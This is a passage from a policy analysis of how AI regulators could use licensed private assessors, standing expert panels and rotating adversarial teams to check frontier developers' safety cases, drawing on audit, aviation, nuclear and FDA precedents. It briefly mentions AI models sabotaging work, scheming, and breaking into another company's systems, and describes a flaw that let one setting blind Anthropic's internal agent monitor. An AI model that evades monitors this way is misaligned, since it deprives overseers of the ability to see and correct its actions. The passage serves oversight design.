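The obvious objection to IVOs is that a developer will not keep paying an assessor that causes it trouble. The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Certain polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator.

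The researchers worked with the regulator to divide 473 plants at random into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid it a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

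Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers to satisfy their clients and not merely using bad equipment. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

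This is strong evidence that the way a regulator sets up an audit market can change what auditors report. The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have produced most of the effect, with random assignment adding little.

The July FRONTIER Act contains only a weak version of one of these remedies.

| Feature | Gujarat reform | July FRONTIER Act |
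|---|---|---|
| Choice of assessor | Researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer chooses |
| Payment | A central fund paid a fixed fee | No central fund |
| Re-checks | Independent staff repeated a random sample of measurements | The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce findings, but does not have to |
| Reward for accuracy | Auditors earned more for accurate readings in the second year | None |

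The power to order re-checks is useful, but the text does not require a different IVO to do them. It would be better for another firm or government staff to repeat a random sample of findings every year.

The probability of detecting a lenient report would greatly affect an IVO's incentives under any plausible figures. As an invented example, suppose an IVO earns $10 million a year from one client, and losing its license would cost it $50 million in future profits. If a lenient report carries a 1% chance of losing the license, the expected penalty is $500,000, and it makes financial sense to keep the client happy. If the regulator re-checked a third of all reports and always caught leniency, the expected penalty would be about $17 million.

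Pooled payment would be easy to add. Developers could pay a levy to the regulator, as Australian offshore operators do, and the regulator could use it to pay the IVOs. Random assignment is harder, because there would be few developers and probably few IVOs, and an assessor needs months to learn how a company works. The regulator could randomly assign an IVO for two or three years at a time, after excluding firms that have a conflict of interest or lack the right skills. Even if only two firms remained in the draw, the developer could no longer punish its assessor by dismissing it.

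Frontier AI assessments may be harder to re-check than pollution readings. A second engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument and get a reading close to the truth. A second IVO can rerun a test of a model's hacking skills, but if two IVOs disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, there may be no measurement that settles it. Re-checks would therefore catch false or careless statements of fact much better than generous judgments. Because an assessor can conceal leniency in a judgment more easily than in a number, removing the financial reason for generosity may be even more important for AI.

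### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

A regulator can also come to rely on its assessors so much that it no longer understands what it is approving, as two Boeing 737 MAX crashes illustrate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on the agency's behalf. The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died.

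In its final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, activated wrongly, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did this kind of work said they had felt undue pressure.

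IVOs would be more independent than those employees, because they would work for separate firms and could have other clients. But Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, and FAA specialists did not fully understand the change or see how important the system was, so they could not ask good questions about it. An Under Secretary who received a long IVO report every few months could have the same problem, particularly if no one in the office had worked on frontier models.

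In December 2020 Congress responded with a law that gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf and prohibited managers from interfering with those employees' work. Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not have hired enough engineers to do everything itself. An AI regulator might similarly let IVOs do most of the testing, but have its own staff handle any issue that is new or that could by itself make the model unsafe.

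### The case for licensing private firms

Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, supports the FRONTIER Act. Philanthropists fund it, and it takes no corporate donations, including from frontier developers, so its support is not simply the industry asking for friendly oversight. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the July bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted further improvements.

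The underlying idea appeared earlier in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which suggests that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) makes a related proposal, in which developers that submit to oversight and meet a private body's standards would get some protection from lawsuits.

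Supporters of outside assessors have a good argument about expertise. A private firm can pay what specialists demand, which CAISI cannot. The firm can also drop a useless test within a week, while a government might need months to change a regulation. An IVO that worked for several developers would see how each handled the same problem, and could hold the weakest to the standard of the best.

The argument about competition is much weaker. Firms compete to please whoever chooses them. Under the July bill, the developer chooses, and it may prefer a quick and polite assessment to a thorough one. If the regulator chose the IVOs and gave more work to those that found the most serious confirmed flaws, competition could be an advantage. Supporters of private assessors therefore have the most reason to want the Gujarat remedies.

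Private assessors may also be harder for politicians to control, because the White House could not simply order an IVO's staff to change a report. But the Commerce Secretary appoints the official who grants and revokes licenses, so an administration could threaten an assessor's whole business over one unwelcome finding. Requiring published reasons for every revocation and letting the assessor appeal to a court would make such a threat harder to carry out.

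Critics of this approach would rather build up the government's ability to test models, as Sexton's memo for Third Way recommends. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three current bills, partly for other reasons. Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for their income, but like all government reviewers they would face problems of pay, capture and political pressure.

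The two approaches can support each other. Government staff could repeat some of the IVOs' tests, and IVOs could do routine work that the government lacks the staff to do. Hiring a few dozen good government testers would probably improve the IVOs' assessments too, because an IVO that expects a competent re-check has a reason to be careful.

### The office behind the licenses

The July bill gives very little support to the office the system depends on. It creates the Under Secretary in a single line of the definitions and lets the Commerce Secretary fill the post without Senate confirmation. It authorizes no money for the office and no special pay for technical staff. An earlier draft would have funded CAISI, which the July bill does not mention.

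The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the rules for IVOs, and the criteria for what counts as a significant change to a model or framework. The office would then have to judge license applications, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. It could charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them, not the cost of supervising their assessors.

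An office with so few resources would probably accept the IVOs' reports without much checking. Or it might never license an IVO, because it lacked staff or because an administration did not want the system to start. In that case no developer would ever have to hire one, because a very large developer's duty to do so would begin, at the earliest, one year after the Under Secretary first licensed a firm with capacity to take a client.

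Congress could fix this by setting a date after which very large developers must be assessed, even if no IVO holds a license. Until an IVO was licensed, government staff could do the assessments and charge the developers for them. Congress would also need to fund the office, and could require the Under Secretary to re-check a minimum share of IVO reports each year. The bill already provides for the Government Accountability Office to study each year how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. If that study included the re-check results, Congress could see whether the assessors were honest before a disaster happened.

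## Standing panels of experts

A standing panel is a group of outside experts whom a government appoints for a fixed term to advise on one case after another. Most members keep their jobs at universities, laboratories or hospitals and work for the panel part-time. Unlike private assessors, they don't depend on the developer for business. They also don't report to the managers of the agency they advise.

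The agency chooses panel members for their expertise, has them declare their financial interests, and normally excludes anyone with a stake in the case. It then asks the panel a question, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The company and the agency's reviewers each submit papers, which may reach different conclusions. The panel questions both sides at a hearing, usually in public, and then votes or writes a letter. In a good design, the agency must respond to the published advice but may reject it.

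### The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards

The oldest American example is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS). In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor, Fermi-1, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The committee, then only an internal advisory group, reported to the Atomic Energy Commission that it had too little information to be sure the reactor would not endanger the public. The commission refused to give the report to the state of Michigan and would show it to Congress only in confidence, according to Nuclear News' *The enduring legacy of ACRS* (2023). It then issued the construction permit anyway, with the word "conditional" added. In response, Congress wrote the committee into law in 1957 and made its licensing reports public.

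*42 USC 2039* allows the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards up to 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now appoints for four years and pays by the day. The NRC must send the committee every application to certify a reactor design, and the committee must report on the parts that concern safety. It reports to the NRC's commissioners, not to the staff who review the application, so two separate groups examine each applicant's argument.

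The committee's early reports changed how companies built reactors. Its 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant was the first to call for a study of what would happen if a control rod shot out of the core, which would make the nuclear reaction surge. Designers of large reactors responded by limiting how much any one rod could affect the reaction or adding a mechanical restraint. The same year, the committee wanted the emergency power supplies at a proposed plant near Malibu, California, to be high enough to survive a tsunami. Nobody built that plant, but in 2011 a tsunami flooded the emergency generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

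A 2020 dispute over a small reactor designed by NuScale is a more detailed example. The reactor's water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the reaction. After emergency cooling started, steam could condense into water without boron and collect in the channel that leads back to the core. If enough of this water entered the core, the reaction could restart. In its June 1 letter, *NuScale Areas of Focus* (2020), ACRS said it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until the problem was resolved.

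Two days later NuScale presented the committee with a design change that included holes in an internal pipe. The company must have started work on the holes before it got the letter, though the committee had already discussed the emergency cooling system in April and May. The committee then objected that the change did not cover what operators might do afterward to return the reactor to normal, as NRC's *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation* describes. On July 29 it advised the NRC to issue its final safety report, but asked to review a recovery strategy and other unfinished items later (World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*). In the fall it still disagreed with the staff about boron. It did not stop the approval, but it kept the boron issue open for a future license application.

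The NRC's answer to the June warning was much weaker. Nieh (2020), in *NuScale Area of Focus*, replied for the agency's reactor office: "The staff acknowledges the ACRS's viewpoint." A duty to answer a panel achieves little if a reply like this satisfies it. An AI law could require the regulator to say whether it accepts each of the panel's points, why, and what it will do next.

The committee also has critics. Emche, Greenwald and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former members, for a think tank that wants the NRC to license advanced reactors efficiently. The committee then had ten part-time members, who held about ten full meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings a year. Interviewees overwhelmingly thought it could be valuable, but all agreed that it needed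 to improve, and most wanted shorter reviews limited to safety. Emche and colleagues also recommended that the committee stop badgering staff who could not answer on the spot and stop single members from dominating a subject, which can easily happen on a small panel of eminent people.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the minimum the statute requires and to focus its reviews on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy" (NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*). The focus on new issues is sensible, and Emche and colleagues had suggested something similar. But the committee used to start reviews of general safety problems on its own initiative. According to NRC's *ACRS Review Under Atomic Energy Act*, a flowchart of the committee's remaining duties, it may now raise such a problem only in exceptional circumstances, and has to make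 a case for it to the commissioners. That makes the committee less useful for catching problems the agency has overlooked. The order could not end the committee's reviews of new reactors, because Congress had required them.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 30 advisory committees on drugs, medical devices and other products. It usually decides whether to consult them, and they usually vote. Since the votes are public, researchers can count how often the FDA departs from them.

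*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) studied 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from its committees' advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers. That share overstates how much more cautious the FDA is, because committees vote yes far more often than no, which gives the agency more favorable votes to overrule. In the same study, the FDA overruled favorable and unfavorable votes at fairly similar rates, according to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019).

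*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers only prescription drugs, from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88%. For new drugs, whether the FDA was more often stricter or more lenient than the committees depended on how long the researchers waited before counting disagreements.

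| Votes counted | Favorable votes not followed | Unfavorable votes not followed |
|---|---|---|
| All products, 2008–2015 (Zhang and colleagues) | 23% | 19% |
| New drugs, one year after the vote (Daval and colleagues) | 15% | 12% |
| New drugs, as of November 2022 (Daval and colleagues) | 3% | 33% |

The FDA took a median of 74 days to approve a drug after a favorable committee vote and 700 days after an unfavorable one. The longer gap gave companies time to produce new evidence, so many of these later approvals did not really overrule the committee. But the agency seldom called the committee back to review that evidence. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake if a panel rejected a safety case and the developer returned three months later with better safeguards. The panel should see the revised case, or at least the part it objected to.

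A high rate of agreement also doesn't prove that the panel has influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may persuade the FDA, they may predict what it would have decided without them, or the FDA may set up the meeting to get the answer it wants. A regulator could learn which is true of its own panel by recording its staff's provisional view before each hearing and counting how often the final decision differs from it.

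When advice is public, an agency that goes against it puts its reputation at greater risk. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisers voted almost unanimously against it, and the backlash hurt the agency's reputation. An agency can avoid that risk by not asking for advice. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In 2025 it held only seven, and it went against three of the votes, twice to approve a drug that the advisers had opposed (BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). Seven votes are too few to show a trend, but the fall in meetings is clear. That September, the head of the FDA's drug center said that it wanted to stop holding meetings on individual drugs, which he considered redundant and a lot of work for everyone.

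The FDA also began to convene hand-picked "expert panels", which are not advisory committees. *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports that critics called two of these panels one-sided, and that Daval and Kesselheim argued the practice may break the federal law on advisory committees. The reactor committee has been harder to avoid because the law specifies which applications it must review. An AI statute should do the same, for example by requiring a panel's advice whenever a developer relies on a kind of safety argument that the regulator has never accepted.

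### Finding members without a stake

Federal law generally bars advisers from meetings that could affect their own finances. The FDA can waive the rule if it needs an adviser's expertise enough, or if the financial interest is too small to matter. It must publish the details of the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes a waiver for a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two firms competing with the applicant.

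Waivers were rare overall, covering between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants each year from fiscal year 2015 to 2024. But the cancer drugs committee received 24 between June 2018 and September 2024, while nine other drug committees received none. This may be partly because the cancer committee meets more often. Many leading cancer specialists also work with drug companies. GAO mainly criticized the FDA for secrecy, because the agency still had not issued guidance on how it judges members' financial interests more than 13 years after a law required it to.

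Finding experts without conflicts of interest is probably at least as hard for frontier AI as for cancer drugs. Many of the people who know the most about frontier models work or have worked for a developer, own shares in one, or run tests under contract to one. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would leave a panel of capable people with no experience inside a frontier company, while a loose one would produce a panel that the public had no reason to trust. A regulator could address this by letting conflicted experts give evidence but not vote. The FDA already does something similar with guest speakers, who may address a committee after declaring their interests.

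Disclosure rules also do not stop an agency from choosing people who already agree with it. In July 2026 an FDA committee considered easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. favors. Its members included people who promote the products, as Perrone (2026) reported beforehand in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. The committee narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

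Even ordinary FDA committees are only partly permanent. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* that half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members, chosen for a particular meeting. Temporary members can supply knowledge of a particular disease that the permanent members lack, but appointing them also lets the agency choose half the voters after it knows the question. A panel's chair could instead choose the temporary members from a list the regulator had published in advance.

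Public testimony at a hearing has its own bias. Leah Rand and colleagues studied 1,481 statements to FDA committees about new drugs and new uses, and 43% of the speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, often because the company had paid for their travel. Among patients who had taken the drug and their families, 99% wanted the FDA to approve it (Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings?* (2025)). A hearing on a new AI model would similarly attract customers who had enjoyed early access. People whom a future catastrophe might harm would not know to come, so someone on the panel should have the job of arguing for them.

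### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU already has a standing panel for advanced AI. The European Commission called for applicants in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts on June 1, 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms, and most work at universities. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a member. No member may have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

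The panel mainly advises the AI Office. For a given task, the Commission can appoint one member as rapporteur to lead the work and two others as contributors. The AI Office could ask these three to examine a developer's safety report, which would be close to a panel review of a safety case.

The panel can also, on its own initiative, send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of the members, at least 31 of the 60, must vote for the alert. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers against the developer or close the matter. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it gets an answer.

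Three details of the procedure could make alerts rare:

- **Access to evidence.** If 20 members agree, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. But only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read them, so most of the people voting on an alert could not see the best evidence for it.
- **Pay.** The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for an alert that they prepare on their own initiative.
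- **Reasons.** The AI Office must explain a refusal to request documents. The regulation does not require it to explain why it closed an alert.

On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Commission's page on the panel, updated on November 5, mentions no qualified alert. This is weak evidence about whether the procedure works, because only five months have passed and the panel could have sent an alert confidentially. A better test would be how quickly the panel could act on a serious warning. Letting 20 members send an alert, and giving all voters at least a confidential summary of the evidence, would make a fast response more likely.

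### Panels in American and British proposals

The July version of the FRONTIER Act also provides for expert panels, each covering one or more catastrophic risks, to advise the Under Secretary of Commerce on granting and revoking assessors' licenses. A panel on biological weapons could say that an assessor's tests were out of date, but nobody would ask it whether a particular model was safe. The U.S. House text lets the Under Secretary decide how to form the panels and does not require them to publish their advice. Since the government would have to recruit these experts anyway, Congress could also let the Under Secretary send them assessors' reports that developers dispute.

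The campaign group ControlAI wants a much stronger regulator, with an AI Security Board that could order developers to shut down models. Its British proposal, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, includes a Scientific Advisory Group to advise the board on new capabilities, risks and security measures. The American version would recruit the group from universities such as MIT and Stanford. Neither version specifies terms of office, conflict-of-interest rules or whether the group would publish its advice. These omissions matter because professors can consult for AI companies, own shares in them or depend on them for research funding and computing power.

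### A judge rather than an attacker

The reactor committee's history shows that a panel can find dangerous flaws. It made many of its most important contributions in the 1960s, when the NRC's predecessor had few settled rules and reviews depended on engineering judgment. AI safety is at a similar stage, which is a good reason to want a panel with experience in several fields. A biologist, a security engineer and a machine learning researcher may each see a gap that the others would miss. Because the same people would review arguments from different developers, they could also notice if the regulator had accepted an argument from one company but rejected it from another.

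Someone attacking a safety case has to spend weeks running tests, reading logs and following up suspicions that mostly lead nowhere. Part-time panel members cannot do much of this. Reactors take years to design and build, so the nuclear committee could return to the same problem at several meetings. But five AI developers could produce 60 safety cases a year, and a panel with ten full meetings a year would have to deal with six at each one. It would end up reading summaries, which would favor developers that write good ones.

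A panel is therefore better suited to judging an argument that others have already attacked. Government staff, private assessors or an adversarial team would first look for flaws and test the model. The panel would hear only the objections that they and the developer could not resolve, and any new kind of safety argument. For example, it might have to decide whether a monitor that caught 95% of planted sabotage attempts is good enough when those attempts were cruder than a capable model's would be. Three members with full access to the evidence could hear such a narrow question in a few days, without waiting for the full panel to meet. They should still be free to raise flaws that both sides missed, since the reactor committee often did so.

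## Adversarial teams that change from case to case

A standing panel can settle a dispute about a safety case only after someone has challenged the case. For each case, a regulator could appoint a temporary team of about six people to argue, within a fixed time, that the system is not safe enough. The team would submit its objections, respond to the developer's answers and disband. The regulator would choose different people for the next case.

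Unlike a neutral reviewer, who must also weigh a safety case's strengths, an opposing team can spend all its time on the weaknesses because someone else will make the decision. DeepMind's external reviewers deliberately took this attitude. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls trying to show that a system is unsafe a powerful way to counter confirmation bias in the people who wrote the case. Their review took about four person-months, so a full-time team of six could do as much work in about three weeks.

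### Putting the system on trial

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that regulators read a "risk case", or counter-case, from outside experts alongside the developer's safety case. The proposal was a response to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's point that safety arguments often leave out important ways for things to go wrong, and that a person who evaluates only the written argument may not notice. For example, a developer might show carefully that hackers cannot steal its model, but never mention that the model writes code for the company's security system.

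After the Nimrod crash, Haddon-Cave wanted to turn safety cases into risk cases. Clymer and colleagues would use both, and compare the process to putting the AI system on trial. The developer argues that the system is safe, outside experts argue that it isn't, and the regulator decides after several rounds of replies and an in-person hearing.

They also want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organizations to achieve this. Equal effort is probably more than the regulator needs, because the opposing team only has to refute one important step in the safety case. Equal access to the evidence matters more, since the team cannot attack a monitoring system it has not seen.

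*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had already suggested in 2020 that AI developers pay for red teams together, so that smaller companies could use better ones than they could afford alone. A regulator could similarly keep a list of vetted reviewers and charge all developers for it. Clymer and colleagues do not say whether the same experts should write every risk case, but there is a good statistical reason to vary them.

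### Shared blind spots

Suppose a safety case contains a serious flaw, and each of three teams has a 50% chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

Now suppose the three teams share a blind spot that hides the flaw from all of them 20% of the time. Perhaps all their members trained in machine learning, and none has ever run a large computer network. The rest of the time, each team still has a 50% chance. The probability that all three miss the flaw is then:

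0.2 + (0.8 × 0.125) = 0.3, or 30%

Some of this increase occurs because each team now has only a 40% chance of finding the flaw. But even if the teams were good enough elsewhere to bring each one's overall chance back to 50%, all three would still miss the flaw about 24% of the time.

| Teams, each with a 50% chance outside any blind spot | Chance that all of them miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three independent teams | 12.5% |
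| Three teams that share the blind spot | 30% |
| Ten teams that share the blind spot | 20.1% |
| Two teams that share the blind spot and one that doesn't | 20% |

One team with a different background helps more than seven extra teams of the same kind. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows how large AI reviewers' blind spots are, but research on group decisions supports the general point. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite studies by Hollenbeck and colleagues in which members whose recommendations closely matched were redundant and added less to a team than members whose recommendations were uncorrelated.

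The regulator therefore has to vary the team's backgrounds as well as its members. If it replaces six machine learning researchers with six others who trained at the same universities and worked at the same companies, the new team may miss what the old one missed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect how models interact with people and other systems. They recommend teams with a mix of skills. For a case about internal deployment, that could mean adding a network engineer and someone who has investigated fraud by employees.

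Teams that use the same tools can also share a blind spot. In July and August 2026, two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. If every opposing team used the same model to read a developer's logs, every team could miss the same thing. The regulator should vary the models too, and avoid relying on one made by the developer under review.

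Each safety case gets only one opposing team, so the three teams in the example would usually work on successive cases. Developers often reuse an argument from one model to the next, so a later team may catch a flaw that an earlier one missed, but by then the first model may have been in use for months.

### Assigned and sincere opposition

A devil's advocate has the job of criticizing a proposal, whatever they think of it. Researchers have often compared this technique with dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions. An opposing team can do both by writing a list of defeaters, which resembles devil's advocacy, and a counter-case, which is closer to dialectical inquiry.

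Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) had fast-rising middle managers make strategic decisions in groups. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better decisions than groups that aimed for consensus, and their members reported rethinking their own assumptions more. Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocacy, which De Dreu and Weingart summarize, also found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques had outperformed unopposed expert advice.

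Neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry is clearly better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* reports an experiment with 25 groups in which groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans than groups using dialectical inquiry.

The evidence from real organizations is less encouraging. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of 78 articles, notes that four decades of research on disagreement among managers had produced inconsistent findings. De Dreu and Weingart warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict intensifies. Conflict with a temporary team may be less likely to intensify than conflict between colleagues, because the team's members don't have to work with the developer afterward. The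 regulator could also limit conflict by having the two sides exchange most of their arguments in writing.

A different problem, raised by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, is that people respond less well to a critic who is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes Nemeth's description of one experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favored a low payment. Some participants then met a person who argued for a high payment, either because that was the person's real opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both versions.

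An earlier experiment compared sincere dissent with devil's advocacy and found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced. Sincere dissent worked better, even when participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the position they were assigned to argue. Nemeth explains in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

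This finding probably matters less for safety cases than for ordinary meetings. Nemeth studied how dissent changes other people's thinking, while much of an opposing team's value comes from the flaws it finds. If a team shows that a monitor misses half of all sabotage attempts, the developer has to fix the monitor whether or not the team was sincere. Sincerity matters more when the objection depends on judgment, such as whether five tests of stealth are enough, because a regulator could dismiss that objection as something the team had to say.

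The regulator can make the challenge somewhat more sincere by choosing people who already doubt the case. It could send a summary of the main argument to 20 people on its list, ask each for their most serious doubt and how likely they think the argument is to fail, and pick the team mostly from those with a specific doubt they believe in. It should be wary of people who would oppose any release, because the developer and the regulator would soon learn to ignore them.

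A team should also be free to report that it tried hard and found nothing serious. Such a report would be useful evidence for the safety case and would make other teams' objections more believable.

Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power comes from being unanimous, so even a mistaken challenger frees other people to disagree. A junior official with doubts about a popular company's safety case might find it easier to speak up after an outside team has challenged it.

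### What rotation gains and loses

People who review the same company for years come to know it well, but may also start to trust it too much. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has struggled with this trade-off since it began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978, and has repeatedly changed how long an inspector may stay at one site. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the history up to the seven-year limit, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest change.

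| Year | Longest stay | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep inspectors objective |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Forced moves were likely to drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | To keep inspectors objective and get a fresh look at each plant |
| 1998 | 7 years, phased in as a pilot | To save money on moves |
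| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling the posts |

The NRC loosened the limit four times, mostly to save money or keep staff, not because it had found that long-serving inspectors were just as objective. Callan thought the five-year limit had probably helped objectivity, but had no measurements to show it. The record is therefore much better evidence about the drawbacks of rotation than about its benefits.

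The largest of those drawbacks would mostly not apply to AI. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the ten-year limit because the old one forced inspectors to move at least every seven years, which made the posts hard to fill. Members of an opposing team would not have to relocate to review a safety case.

Lost knowledge is a more serious problem. In 1983 Congress's auditors found that an inspector typically took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. Callan reports that in November 1997 junior resident inspectors had been at their current sites for an average of only 1.36 years, so many were presumably still learning. Rotation was only one cause, since 22% of resident inspectors had left the program that year. An opposing team that works for three weeks would never know a developer as well as these inspectors knew their plants.

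Financial auditors also face rotation rules. Some countries require only the partner in charge to change after a set time, while others require a company to replace its whole audit firm. Changing the partner may improve the work, because the old partner expects a successor to check it. Changing the firm is riskier, because a new firm starts with much less than a new partner, who inherits the existing files and staff, and it may miss errors while it learns the business. A regulator should therefore change the people who attack a safety case but keep the records and some people who know the company.

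Newcomers can learn enough for a narrow task, as an example from AI shows. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe how the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitoring would probably miss that activity. METR said this flaw was far from obvious without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which the employee could get because Anthropic gave METR access to its internal systems. A new team that had only the safety case would almost certainly have missed the flaw.

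Government supervisors who follow the developer all year could supply much of this knowledge. They could brief each new team on the developer's systems, the earlier objections and the developer's answers. The team should read the safety case before this briefing, so that it doesn't start with the supervisors' assumptions. One member of the previous team could also return as a guide, without helping to write the new objections.

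The NRC's rules contain other inexpensive ideas. NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026) requires resident inspectors at certain fuel plants to spend at least a week each year inspecting another site, and sets a goal of about three months of overlap between outgoing and incoming inspectors. Under NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees.

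Exceptions can weaken a rotation rule. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that in 2024 the agency began allowing repeat tours at the same reactor site without changing its seven-year limit or its objectivity standard. The office cleared the assignment it was investigating, but warned that inconsistent guidance can create the appearance of a conflict of interest. An AI regulator will face pressure to reappoint a few excellent reviewers, so it should decide in advance how often one person may review the same developer.

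Forming a new team for each case also requires enough reviewers. If five developers produced 60 safety cases a year, six-person teams would have 360 places to fill. Even if each reviewer served three times a year, the regulator would need 120 of them, which is probably more than it could find. With about 30 reviewers, it could instead use adversarial teams only for the 15 or so cases that use a new kind of argument or involve the greatest possible harm.

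### Common failures and how to prevent them

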